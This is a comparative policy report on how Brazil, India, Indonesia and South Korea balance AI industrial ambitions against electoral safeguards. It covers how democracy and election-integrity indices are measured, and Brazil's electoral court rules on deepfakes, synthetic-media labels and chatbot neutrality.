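# How Middle-Power Democracies Balance AI Industrial Ambition Against Electoral Integrity Safeguards

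## What middle powers want from AI and what they want to protect in elections

The democratic governments of Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Korea want a larger share of the artificial intelligence industry. They subsidise computing centres, sponsor models that work in national languages and court foreign technology companies. They also have to run elections in which voters encounter AI-generated images, voices and videos, mostly on foreign-owned platforms. These aims may conflict, because a state that needs chips, data centres and investment from technology companies has a reason to be lenient with them, and perhaps with the politicians who campaign with their products. The two aims may instead have little to do with each other, and weak election rules may have older, more domestic causes.

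### Four states and a loose label

A middle power is a state that has regional influence and some diplomatic reach but does not lead the world. In AI, the leaders are the United States and China. The London institute Chatham House, in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), uses the term for countries that cannot compete with those two but still try to influence how AI develops and who governs it.

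Scholars do not agree on which states are middle powers. *The Role of Middle Powers in the Global Disorder* (Wulf, 2026) names all four states in this comparison, but notes that the term has no accepted definition and that India has not considered itself one. *Whose Middle Power Moment?* (Dória and de Carvalho, 2026) points out that Brazil has historically refused the label and prefers "global player", that Indonesia wrote it into a national development plan only under President Joko Widodo, and that India is closer to an aspiring great power. The survey behind Gateway House's *Tested, Trusted, Torn?* (2026) groups India, Brazil and Indonesia with Germany and South Africa and leaves out South Korea. *The Rise of Authoritarian Middle Powers* (Desrosiers and Cheeseman, 2026) describes a newer, authoritarian kind. This comparison covers only states where incumbents can lose elections, because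 governments that cannot lose them face a different problem.

These four countries are grouped more for their circumstances than for their identity. India had more than 960 million registered voters in 2024 and Indonesia about 204 million; Brazil has more than 150 million. South Korea's electorate is far smaller, but it has one of the strongest AI industries outside the two leaders. All four have voted recently: India and Indonesia in 2024, South Korea for a president in June 2025, and Brazil in October 2026. All four also campaign heavily on US-owned platforms. In India's 2024 general election, for example, candidates (mainly the incumbent) reached voters through YouTube, Facebook, X, Instagram and WhatsApp, as Calabrese and Müller recount in *The Election Year 2024 and Tech Policy around the World*. South Korea is a partial exception, because the domestic companies Naver and Kakao run large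 platforms of their own.

Middle powers start from different positions in AI. The Global AI Index for 2024, which Chatham House reproduces, ranks South Korea sixth, India tenth and Indonesia 49th.

### What AI industrial policy consists of

AI industrial policy is the public money, tax relief, computing capacity, procurement and light regulation that a state uses to build a national AI industry. Governments often prefer the phrase "sovereign AI", meaning roughly the ability to develop and use AI in line with national interests. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts 185 government-backed projects of this kind as of June 2026. Of these, 59 percent are infrastructure, which covers data centres, supercomputers, clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models) and schemes that give researchers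 and firms time on them. Another 32 percent are models, and 9 percent are national datasets. India has 11 projects, more than any other country. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) places India and South Korea in the small group of countries with working programmes in all three areas of computing, models and data.

That count has no separate categories for tax relief or light regulation, though both matter a good deal for elections. Tax relief includes, for example, waiving duty on imported servers or income tax on a data centre operator. Light regulation means postponing a binding AI law, writing exemptions into one, or relying on voluntary guidelines. A finance ministry can grant tax relief without affecting anything voters see. Light regulation is more delicate because a postponed law may be the one that would have required labels on AI-made video.

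The motives differ by country. Chatham House finds that India and Indonesia stress public services and local languages, while South Korea talks more about autonomy. Its lead strategist wants "full-stack" control, with no critical part of the system in foreign hands. No country is close to that. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how the supply chain narrows to a few firms at several points. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures and packages the chips. A few Korean and US firms supply the fast memory used with them, Nvidia sells the leading processors and the software most developers use, and a handful of cloud companies rent out the computing power. South Korea is both a supplier and a customer. Its A.X K1, a very large model that a consortium led by SK Telecom trained from scratch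 under a government programme, ran on Nvidia chips.

Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. More than three-fifths of the projects CNAS tracks disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve a US company.

A country that builds data centres at home may still not control them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States, using data up to the third quarter of 2024, and found that US companies operated 18 percent of them by number but 48 percent by investment value. The estimate is rough, because the researchers could not identify an operator for about half the projects and used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. They also found more than $10 billion of projects without an identifiable US or Chinese operator in countries such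 as India and South Korea. The operator's nationality matters legally because, under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel a US-headquartered company to hand over data it stores abroad.

Dependence can also mean losing a service suddenly. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the controls ended, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts. The directive did not concern elections, but ministers who negotiate with Washington or US technology companies now know that it happened.

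### Three kinds of election safeguard

Electoral integrity is the degree to which an election meets agreed standards, from writing the rules to settling disputes. AI mainly affects the campaign. Synthetic media are images, audio or video that someone has made or altered with AI, whether or not they meant to deceive. A deepfake is a type of synthetic media in which a person appears to say or do something they did not. Legal definitions vary by country and sometimes decide the outcome of legal cases.

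An election body, the court or commission that runs elections and enforces campaign rules, does much of the work of protecting elections. Brazil's is a court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE), and India's is the Election Commission. Some of these bodies are permanent and others exist only around a vote, and some countries divide administration, oversight and dispute settlement among several bodies, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Electoral Authorities Need an AI Framework* notes. The safeguards fall into three groups.

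| Safeguard | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on campaigns | Candidates, parties and their staff; in some countries anyone who posts campaign material | The election body, with courts on appeal | Mostly in a set time around a vote |
| Duties on platforms | Social media, video, search and messaging companies | A ministry, a regulator, a court or the election body | All year, sometimes with tighter terms near a vote |
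| Action against domestic influence operations | Parties, state agencies, contractors and hired accounts | Police, prosecutors, courts and legislatures; platforms under their own policies | All year, since the operations also run between elections |

Campaign rules typically ban some deepfakes, require labels on other synthetic media, or prohibit new AI-made content just before polling day. Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, adopted all three measures for 2026, with a 72-hour blackout (Mann 2026, *Brazil's Electoral Court Tightens Internet and AI Rules for 2026 Vote*). Election-period rules, which apply only or more strictly during a set period around a vote, can lead to disputes about when that period begins. In September 2026 the TSE voted 4–3 not to punish the presidential candidate Flávio Bolsonaro for an AI-made likeness of his father, reasoning that his party had shown it at a private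 event before his candidacy was official (Savarese 2026, *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes*).

Some campaign rules are not law. *Speech and Elections*, from the International Foundation for Electoral Systems (IFES), an election-assistance organisation, classifies election commission guidelines and party codes of conduct as "soft law", where practical standards often appear first. Calabrese and Müller think soft law is useful only alongside real enforcement.

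Platforms' duties go beyond removing content. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections, and the European Commission enforces this requirement. Takedown orders are stronger. They are binding instructions from a court or government body to remove or block content. Taiwan, outside the four, has a cautious version with several steps. Under its 2023 amendment, a candidate who appears in a suspect clip may ask the police for a forensic examination. If the police confirm a deepfake, the candidate can demand its removal, platforms have two days to comply, and the Central Election Commission can fine those that do not. In three years, nobody has used this procedure to report an election deepfake. Lin (2026), in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works*, blames the safeguards for free expression that legislators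 built into it.

Any duty placed on platforms raises the question of safe harbour, a platform's legal protection, usually conditional, from liability for what its users post. Suppose a user posts a fake clip in which a candidate seems to accept a bribe, and the candidate flags it to the platform. In the United States, under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the candidate can generally sue the user but not the platform, whether or not the platform reacts. In a country with a notice-based safe harbour, the platform keeps its protection if it removes the flagged clip in time, and may share the user's liability if it does not. In other countries, the flag has no legal effect until a judge orders removal.

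The choice among these designs affects how platforms handle doubtful posts. Under a notice-based rule, a company with a few hours to decide will tend to delete, because removing a genuine clip does it little harm, while leaving up a fake one may lead to a lawsuit.

A domestic influence operation is coordinated, concealed activity by a country's own state bodies, parties or hired networks to shape opinion at home. Indonesians use the word "buzzer" for a person or account paid to push political or commercial messages online. The practice is common well beyond Indonesia. Calabrese and Müller describe disinformation campaigns in Venezuela's 2024 election, some launched by the ruling party, that used paid troll accounts and fabricated websites against the opposition and journalists. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, reports in *Influence and Political Integrity*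 that parties and governments have also hired online personalities for covert campaigning.

This third safeguard usually has no single statute, so investigators have to build cases from campaign finance law, criminal law and rules on the neutrality of officials. The people they investigate may control their budgets. Officials also tend to focus on foreign actors. International IDEA's *Beyond the "foreign" in FIMI* (FIMI is foreign information manipulation and interference) argues that the usual responses, such as fact-checking, neglect the domestic actors who amplify divisive material for political gain.

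### How ambition could weaken safeguards, and why it might not

A government may soften its rules to please investors, because the companies it wants as partners are often the ones its platform rules bind. Google sells cloud computing and owns YouTube. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and also publishes Llama. CNAS finds that 14 of the 25 national model projects that disclose what they built on used Llama. Officials who want a data centre can lengthen a removal deadline or narrow a liability clause without any company threatening them or asking for the change. Evidence of this would be a rule that was weakened during investment talks, and the strongest evidence would include a minister on record citing the investment.

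Foreign firms and governments may also bargain over the rules directly. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes access to chips as already a means of diplomatic pressure, and CNAS (2026) observes that many countries build their own AI systems partly to protect themselves in case Washington uses it. If middle powers organised a joint AI effort, according to Brookings, the United States could attach licence conditions to advanced GPUs, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, or use security ties to discourage them. That scenario concerns AI cooperation, but the same tools would work in a dispute over platforms. Calabrese and Müller already see US-based platforms resisting European enforcement and technology companies pressing the US administration to help them. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds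 that reliance on foreign providers "may constrain policy autonomy even without formal political coercion".

Middle powers have some leverage of their own. US firms need Korean memory chips, and Indonesia, which has roughly half the world's nickel reserves, banned exports of raw ore in 2020 and faced the trade disputes that followed, as Dória and de Carvalho note.

The remaining route to weak safeguards is domestic politics. Incumbents who benefit from manipulation can leave it unregulated and give "innovation" as the reason. A ruling party with a large network of paid accounts does not want a law that would expose them, so it may warn that regulation would frighten off start-ups. In this case AI ambition is the excuse for weak safeguards, not their cause, and the same party would presumably have found another excuse in a country with no AI programme. This route is hard to tell from the first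 by reading speeches, because ministers say much the same thing in both, but the two differ in who gains from the gap in the law.

Another view is that the two aims barely affect each other. A ban on deepfakes of candidates restricts candidates, but it does not raise a data centre's electricity bill or affect a company training a model on medical records in Korean or Hindi. Different ministries and courts usually handle the two subjects, so a state can support its AI industry generously while regulating campaigns strictly. This view is weaker where the two areas overlap, as when firms own both cloud services and platforms, or when labelling duties apply to makers of AI tools as well as campaigners. How much it explains depends on the size of that overlap in each country.

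A third view is that strict rules may not protect elections at all. Officials who can order false videos removed could use the same power against embarrassing ones. CIVICUS (2025), a global alliance of civil society groups, ranks Singapore's deepfake regulation among the world's most advanced but adds that heavy state control there limits open debate. Badgi (2026) writes in *Deepfakes Are Dominating Global Elections, and Regulation Is Playing Catch-Up* that governments struggle to tell political expression from deception, so even well-meaning officials have trouble applying such rules. If this view is right, an incumbent might favour tough content rules because they are useful against opponents, and a government that loosened them under pressure from investors could leave its elections freer. IFES advises election bodies to act only on matters that directly affect their mandate, such as false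 voting instructions or clear breaches of the campaign code, and to publish the standard they applied, the evidence, the decision-maker's name and how to appeal.

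## How electoral integrity and domestic influence operations are measured

Researchers measure electoral integrity mostly by asking experts on a country to rate it on fixed questions, then combining the ratings into a score. Influence operations are harder to measure because the people who run them try to hide what they do. AI capacity is easier to measure because analysts can count money, chips and patents, but these counts don't measure what a country's government wants.

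### Rating a single election

The dataset that most directly measures electoral integrity is Perceptions of Electoral Integrity (PEI), run by an academic network called the Electoral Integrity Project. Its founders wanted to distinguish real malpractice from the complaints of sore losers, as Norris, Frank and Martínez i Coma explain in *Measuring Electoral Integrity around the World*. About a month after polls close, the project asks experts on the country to judge the election. The project's *Electoral Integrity Global Report 2023* lists the eleven parts they assess: electoral laws, procedures, district boundaries, voter registration, party registration, media coverage, campaign finance, the voting process, the vote count, the results and the electoral authorities.

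The original questionnaire had 49 items, but the project later dropped two, on postal and internet voting. *Perception of Electoral Integrity Index*, an entry in the data catalogue of Gothenburg's Quality of Government Institute, describes how the score is calculated. The project fills in any question an expert skips with that expert's own average, adds up the 47 answers and rescales the total to run from 0 to 100. For example, if answers run from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) and an expert answers 40 questions with an average of 4, the seven skipped questions each count as a 4 and the total is 188. Totals can run from 47 to 235, so the score is (188 − 47) / (235 − 47), or 75 out of 100.

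This sum weights every question equally, so high scores for voter registration can offset low ones for campaign finance. AI-made content could affect scores mainly under media coverage and campaign finance, so an expert who thought deepfakes had distorted a vote would have few questions in which to record that view.

The latest release, Garnett, James and Caal-Lam's *Perceptions of Electoral Integrity, (PEI-11.0)* (2025), covers 643 elections and 5,605 expert responses, or about nine per election. If nine experts' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, their average has a standard error of about 5 points. Only 10 percent of the experts approached in 2024 replied, and the standard error does not account for any differences between them and those who did not. According to the Electoral Integrity Project's *Perceptions of Electoral Integrity* page, interns at Emory University help to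 find experts.

PEI also changed its method. From 2023 it combines four indices (contestation, participation, deliberation and adjudication) instead of summing eleven parts. Brazil's 2022 election was scored under the old method and the 2024 elections in India and Indonesia under the new one, so Brazil's score is not directly comparable with the other two. South Korea's presidential election of June 2025 took place too late to be included in the release.

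### How V-Dem turns opinions into estimates

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, rates countries by year, not by election. Usually at least five of its more than 4,200 experts answer each question for each country. Nord, Altman and colleagues report in *Democracy Report 2026* that 61 percent of the experts were born in or live in the main country they rate, and 77 percent have a doctorate.

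Experts use the same scale differently. One person's "rarely" is another's "about half the time", and averaging their answers would mix up the state of the country with the temperament of the coders. V-Dem uses a statistical model to separate the two. It assumes that each country has a true level *z* in a given year, which no one observes. Each coder perceives it with some error and gives a rating according to private cut-offs. The probability that a coder gives a rating of *k* or lower is

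P(rating ≤ k) = Φ(γₖ − βz)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, γₖ is the coder's personal cut-off between *k* and the next rating up, and β is the coder's reliability.

Suppose a country has *z* = 0.5 and two coders, one lenient and one strict, both have β = 1. If the lenient coder's cut-off between 2 and 3 is at 0, that coder has a 69 percent chance of giving the country a 3 or better. If the strict coder's cut-off is at 1, the chance is 31 percent. The model can attribute the resulting difference in scores to the coders only if it also has their ratings of other countries. V-Dem therefore has some experts rate several countries, which links the coders' scales. This link is weaker for a country whose coders rate no others.

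The model produces a probability distribution for each country and year. V-Dem publishes the median as the score, along with an interval around it that contains 68 percent of the probability, roughly one standard deviation on each side.

V-Dem then combines many such estimates into indices between 0 and 1. Its Electoral Democracy Index (*E*) covers the quality of elections along with freedom of expression, the media and association. The liberal component (*L*) covers courts, legislatures and civil liberties. The Liberal Democracy Index joins them:

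LDI = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

The exponent lowers middling electoral scores, and the last term gives full credit only to countries that do well on both measures. Brazil's 2025 values of 0.78 and 0.91 give a score of 0.70.

### Counting influence operations

V-Dem's main indices do not separately measure covert online manipulation, but the Digital Society Project, which uses V-Dem's experts and model, does. In its survey, experts rate how often "the government and its agents" use social media to spread "misleading viewpoints or false information" to their own population, and they answer the same question about major parties and candidates (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026, *Digital Society Survey Codebook*). The scale runs from 0 (on all key political issues) to 4 (never, or almost never), so higher scores mean less of this activity. The data cover every year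 from 2000 to 2025.

The definitions are usefully broad. "Agents" include people with no official post who do "off-book" work for the government, and social media include WhatsApp and Signal as well as public platforms. But experts rate the range of issues on which false information appears, not its volume, reach or effect. All major parties share one score, so a country where one party runs a huge network and its rivals run none may look the same as a country where every party runs a small one. A ruling party's volunteers could also count under either question, depending on whether a coder thinks they work for the government or only for the party.

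The project converts its estimates back to the 0–4 range for readers who find the model's scale hard to interpret. A country with a 20 percent probability of being in category 0, 50 percent in category 1 and 30 percent in category 2 gets a converted score of 1.1 (0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2). Mechkova and colleagues advise against using any score based on three or fewer coders. They also disclose that Facebook paid for the first round of data collection. The questions about governments and parties do not rate Facebook, but the company has an interest in how people assign blame for what happens on its platform.

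A separate question covers false information from foreign governments, so researchers can check how much attention foreign and domestic falsehoods each deserve. The Jakarta Post's *Foreign interference used as alibi in democracies* (2025) reports a think-tank head's complaint that democracies sometimes use foreign meddling to distract from domestic problems. A V-Dem Institute policy brief explains why domestic falsehoods are an electoral matter: misinformed voters cannot judge what their government has done.

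Before these ratings became available, researchers relied on inventories from the Oxford Internet Institute. Samantha Bradshaw and Philip Howard used the term "cyber troops" for government or party actors who manipulate opinion online. They and their colleagues searched news reports in several languages, read the academic literature and consulted country specialists, then listed the countries where they found evidence of such activity. The list grew from 28 countries in 2017 to 81 in the 2020 edition, published in January 2021. The growth reflected both a real increase and better searching. The method was also biased toward listing countries with investigative reporters and independent courts, because more evidence comes to light there than in countries where people are afraid to investigate.

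Researchers now depend mostly on the Digital Society ratings for yearly comparisons across countries. They study particular operations through platforms' notices, such as Meta's announcements of account networks it has removed. The notices cover real cases, which the ratings do not, but each company decides what to look for and publish.

### Freedom on the Net

Freedom House, a US nonprofit, scores countries' internet freedom from 0 to 100 each year. Its analysts answer 21 questions worth up to 25 points for access, 35 for limits on content and 40 for violations of users' rights. A country with 70 or more points is rated "free", one with 40 to 69 "partly free", and one below 40 "not free". One question, worth four points, covers manipulation of online information by governments or other powerful actors. A state that ran an extensive buzzer network would therefore lose at most four points,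 unless it also blocked sites or arrested people.

Freedom House's 2026 edition, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, found that internet freedom had declined globally for a sixteenth consecutive year. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that 9.1 percent of internet users live in "free" countries. *Freedom on the Net 2026*, a summary by the VPN review site VPNLab.io, lists 38 countries, with scores from 91 for Estonia to 9 for Iran, and gives the coverage period as June 2025 to May 2026, which excludes Brazil's October campaign. The 2024 edition rated all four countries in this comparison "partly free", a category too broad to show most of the differences between them. Freedom House publishes no error range, so readers cannot tell whether a one-point change is meaningful.

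### What AI rankings count

The Global AI Index, from the British company Tortoise Media, ranks countries on investment, innovation and implementation. It uses 111 indicators from 28 sources, as the Center for News, Technology and Innovation (CNTI) notes. Another common measure, the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights, assesses whether a state could use AI in public services. Its 2024 edition had about 40 indicators covering government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure.

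Neither measures government ambition. A country can rank high because private firms invest heavily there, even if its government does little, and a government can announce a large programme and stay near the bottom for years. The CNAS count of government-backed projects comes closer, although it counts a supercomputer and a small language dataset equally.

### The four countries side by side

V-Dem is the best source for a worked example because it covers all four countries for the same year and gives a standard deviation for each score. The values below are for 2025, from Nord and colleagues.

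| Country | Electoral democracy | Liberal component | Liberal democracy | World rank (liberal democracy) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 0.82 ± 0.053 | 0.91 ± 0.034 | 0.74 ± 0.056 | 22 | Liberal democracy |
| Brazil | 0.78 ± 0.054 | 0.91 ± 0.031 | 0.70 ± 0.055 | 28 | Electoral democracy, possibly liberal |
| Indonesia | 0.46 ± 0.059 | 0.56 ± 0.078 | 0.30 ± 0.045 | 99 | Electoral autocracy, possibly a democracy |
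| India | 0.38 ± 0.046 | 0.58 ± 0.071 | 0.26 ± 0.034 | 105 | Electoral autocracy |

Whether a gap between two scores is likely to be real depends on its size relative to its uncertainty. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares. South Korea leads Brazil by 0.04 on liberal democracy, and the standard deviation of that gap is √(0.056² + 0.055²), or 0.078, so the lead is only half a standard deviation. Indonesia leads India by the same 0.04, about 0.7 standard deviations, and by 0.08 on electoral democracy, about 1.1. All three gaps could easily be noise. Brazil's lead over Indonesia is 0.40, more than five standard deviations, which is too large to be plausibly explained by error.

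The table clearly shows only that experts rated South Korea and Brazil far above Indonesia and India in 2025. The order within each pair is uncertain, despite the countries' different ranks.

Comparing ranks between editions needs similar care, because V-Dem recalculates all years with each release and a country can lose places when others gain. The Wire's *Democracy declines globally, India among largest electoral autocracies* reported that India fell from 100th to 105th on the liberal index, but that drop alone does not show that India became less democratic. To find out whether a country changed, researchers should compare two years within one edition. Nord and colleagues do this for South Korea, which was on their list of autocratising countries a year earlier and is now close to qualifying as a democratising one. In between, the Constitutional Court removed President Yoon Suk Yeol over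 his declaration of martial law.

### Why four countries cannot show a correlation

Even if the four countries ranked in exactly the same order on AI ambition and electoral integrity, the match would not meet the 5 percent significance threshold that social scientists usually use. Four countries can be ranked in 24 orders, so chance alone would produce a perfect match or a perfect reversal 2 times in 24, or about 8 percent of the time.

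A correlation computed from the scores is little more informative. With four cases, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.9 to nearly +1, and that interval ignores measurement error in the scores. When the gaps within each pair are too small to distinguish from that error, the four countries provide roughly one comparison, between a higher pair (South Korea and Brazil) and a lower pair (India and Indonesia). The two pairs differ in many ways besides AI policy, most obviously population.

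The selection of countries is also a problem because all four governments want a larger AI industry. A study of that ambition's effects would need to include countries without it. Adding 60 more countries would help with the small sample size, but the study would still need a way to measure ambition.

Dates are more informative than correlations here. V-Dem has classed India as an electoral autocracy since 2017, five years before ChatGPT's release, so the current competition for AI investment did not start the decline in India's score. It could still have affected the score later. Testing for that would require tracking particular rules and checking whether a ministry weakened them before, during or after talks with investors.

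### Whether India counts as a democracy

V-Dem sorts countries into four classes using cut-offs on its indices. To count as an electoral democracy, a country needs an Electoral Democracy Index above 0.5 and adequate scores for free and multiparty elections. Indonesia's 0.46 is within one standard deviation of that cut-off, so V-Dem places it in a "grey zone". India's 0.38 is about 2.6 standard deviations below the cut-off, which puts it outside the grey zone.

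Indian officials reject the label. In 2021 the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said it came from self-appointed custodians who could not bear that India did not seek their approval. Sanjeev Sanyal and Aakanksha Arora of the Economic Advisory Council to the Prime Minister made a more detailed objection in a 2022 working paper on why India does poorly on global perception indices. They argued that the indices relied on a small, anonymous group of experts answering subjective questions. They also found the results implausible because India's recent scores resembled those of the 1970s Emergency, when the government jailed opponents and censored newspapers. They wanted Indian think tanks to produce rival indices, and the World Bank to demand more transparency from the existing ones, because its governance indicators draw on them.

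Open Magazine's *Assembly Elections 2026* renewed the criticism after this year's report, calling the label a fashion among Western political scientists and objecting to sorting countries into watertight categories.

V-Dem's method partly addresses these objections. Most of its coders have a personal tie to the country they rate, the model corrects for harsh and lenient coders, and the dataset includes the number of experts who contributed to each score. V-Dem keeps the experts' names confidential to protect them, which is reasonable in countries where criticism is risky, but it prevents outsiders from checking who they are. The method is least able to answer the objection to the comparison with the Emergency, because readers have to trust that experts rating the 1970s from memory or from books use the same scale as experts rating last year.

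Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, Michael Coppedge, John Gerring, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Jan Teorell, share the critics' doubts about its categories. In a commentary printed with the 2026 report, they write that the breakpoints between classes are arbitrary and that countries in different classes may be quite similar, though they rate the quality of the underlying data very highly. India's score is too far below 0.5 for measurement error to change its classification, but a threshold of 0.35 would make it a democracy with the same score.

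How India rates as a democracy depends on the definition. Under a minimal definition, a democracy is a system in which governing parties lose elections. India qualifies because the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party lost its parliamentary majority in 2024 and had to govern in coalition. V-Dem's index also counts whether journalists can criticise the government and whether civic groups can organise, and India does worse by those measures. The minimal definition is enough for comparing states where incumbents face a real risk of defeat, but it is a poor guide to how fair the campaign was.

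### Whether experts overstate decline

The broader complaint is that experts have become more pessimistic everywhere. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024) compared expert ratings with indicators that require little judgement, such as how often incumbents lose and by how much. Those indicators showed little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. The ratings may differ because coders became more pessimistic, perhaps in response to bad news about democracy, or because leaders moved to subtler methods that only human judgement can detect. Little and Meng could not rule out the second explanation, but thought the existing evidence did not establish it.

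Knutsen and colleagues replied for V-Dem in the same journal issue in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They argued that simple counts also require judgement about what to count, and cover only part of what democracy means. An incumbent who wins with 55 percent after taking over the television stations looks the same in the election results as one who wins with 55 percent fairly. Knutsen and colleagues also disputed that coder bias explained the trend.

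Weitzel and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring electoral democracy with observables*, trained a model on observable facts to reproduce V-Dem's expert-based index. This makes the scores depend less on individual coders from year to year, but they still partly reflect the experts' outlook because the model learns from expert scores.

V-Dem's own investigators also disagree about the size of the decline. Nord and colleagues weight countries by population, arguing that gains in the Seychelles do not make up for losses in India, and conclude that democracy for the average person is back at its 1978 level. The four investigators prefer to weight countries equally. On that basis, the global average for liberal democracy fell from 0.374 to 0.372 between 2024 and 2025, and 175 of 179 countries showed no statistically significant change. They add that average election quality has stayed flat for a decade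 in countries that still hold elections, and that most of the erosion has come in freedom of expression and association.

Pessimism among coders is unlikely to explain the gap between the two pairs of countries, because it would have to affect those who rate India and Indonesia far more than those who rate Brazil and South Korea. Coders also raise scores, as they did for Brazil after Jair Bolsonaro lost the presidency in 2022. That rise may reflect academics' preference for the winner, and the V-Dem data alone cannot rule this out. Coder bias is a more serious concern for small changes within one country, where a drop of 0.02 after a new platform law would prove nothing either way.

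### What nobody records

No dataset measures how much AI-made political content an average voter sees. Fact-checkers' tallies, such as the Brazilian agency Lupa's count of AI posts, cover only what the checkers found, and a clip with ten views can count as much as one with ten million. Measuring exposure would require a random sample of what people saw, including on WhatsApp, where encryption keeps even the company from reading messages. It would also require a reliable way to recognise synthetic media, which becomes harder to detect as the tools improve.

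Prosecutions and the networks that platforms remove can be counted, but no one records how many domestic operations go unpunished, so the total is unknown. A year without cases may mean that parties followed the rules or that the police did not investigate. Research on paid accounts in Indonesia describes how the trade works but gives no national total to compare with India's or Brazil's.

Records of enforcement are patchy too. No cross-country source records how many takedown orders each country's authority issued in a campaign, whose posts they targeted, how quickly platforms complied, or how many orders a court later reversed. The Digital Society survey comes closest, with questions on how far the state can remove content and how often it censors political posts, but the answers are again expert opinions on a five-point scale.

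## Brazil: the electoral court's AI rules and the Bolsonaro avatar

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs national elections, writes the rules on AI in campaigns and judges the disputes that follow. Three of its seven judges also sit on the Supreme Court, and two come from the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for ordinary federal law. The other two are lawyers whom the president appoints from lists drawn up by the Supreme Court. The judges serve two-year terms that can be renewed once, so the membership can change between the writing of a rule and its first serious test, as it did in 2026.

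### Why the court moved before Congress

The TSE makes rules by issuing resolutions. The Elections Law of 1997 gives it until 5 March of an election year to publish the instructions needed to carry out the statute. Its resolution on campaign advertising, no. 23.610 of December 2019, stays in force from one election to the next, and the judges amend it before each vote. An internal rule, which the TSE cited in a companion resolution on electoral offences, allows changes to such standing resolutions only on listed grounds, such as a finding that a provision is illegal.

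When the electoral court adopted its first AI rules in February 2024, Congress had passed no general law on social media or AI, as the local news site Itabira Online noted. A bill on platforms' duties had passed the Senate in 2020 but then stalled in the lower house.

The court can also make rules closer to an election than Congress can. Under Article 16 of the constitution, a law that changes the electoral process does not apply to an election held within a year of its entry into force. Congress therefore had to finish by early October 2025 for a law to apply to the first round on 4 October 2026. The TSE had until March 2026, because its resolutions formally only carry out existing law. It could therefore still issue a resolution covering a voice-cloning tool released in December 2025, when a new electoral statute would have come too late.

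### What Resolution 23.755 requires

The court first adopted AI rules in Resolution 23.732 of February 2024, for that year's municipal elections. It kept those rules and added more in Resolution 23.755, which it approved unanimously on 2 March 2026. Justice Kassio Nunes Marques drafted the new resolution after a public hearing and 326 written suggestions. He told his colleagues that it was not a package for threatening and punishing candidates, according to the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026). He wanted firm limits online and more freedom to campaign on streets and campuses, where algorithms have no influence.

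The strictest rule, from 2024, bans campaign advertising from using synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a person, living, dead or fictitious, to help or harm a candidacy. The ban applies even if the person consents, as Correio Braziliense (2026) explained in its coverage of the avatar dispute. A party that clones a singer's voice for an endorsement breaks the rule even if it has her written permission.

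Other synthetic content is legal with a label. Whoever is responsible for the advertisement must disclose, prominently and accessibly, that AI made or altered it and which technology they used. Training slides from TRE-MT, the regional electoral court of Mato Grosso, give the example of a studio recording that AI has altered to look as if it were filmed outdoors. The notice must appear on every page of printed material. Since 2026, platforms that sell political promotion have also had to give advertisers a field for declaring AI use.

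The rule requiring labels on synthetic content overlaps with the ban on deepfakes. Before the March 2026 revision, Coura, Liz and Gomes argued in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that the two rules treated similar things differently. A deepfake used to need real footage as a base, but a generative model can now produce the same clip without any. An AI-made video of a candidate waving to a crowd could therefore count as synthetic content, which is allowed with a label, or as a deepfake, which is banned even with one. The revision did not resolve this overlap.

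It did add a blackout from 72 hours before the vote to 24 hours after it, during which nobody may publish, republish or pay to promote new synthetic content showing a candidate or public figure, even with a label. For the first round, the ban ran from 1 to 5 October. Nunes Marques said he wanted to prevent unwelcome surprises at the most critical moment, when a candidate has little time to answer a fake. The resolution does not define "new", so it is unclear whether sharing a September clip on 2 October broke the rule.

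Companies that offer chatbots must not let them rank or recommend candidates, express an electoral preference or suggest a vote, even if the user asks. A voter who asks which candidate is best for someone who cares most about public transport should get no name. The companies must also stop their tools from making sexual images of candidates and from producing advertisements that amount to political violence against women. The resolution has no exemption for small or Brazilian developers, though a government that wanted to protect its AI start-ups might have favoured one.

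Platforms share liability with the poster if they do not immediately remove certain kinds of content, including AI material that breaks the labelling rule or one of the bans. They must also take down near-copies of posts that a court has ordered offline, without waiting for a new order. For some posts, such as false claims discrediting the voting machines, they must act without any court order. The company must then tell the user why it removed the post and offer an appeal, and the user can ask a judge to restore it by showing that it was lawful. Companies that do not file a compliance plan with measurable indicators cannot sell political promotion.

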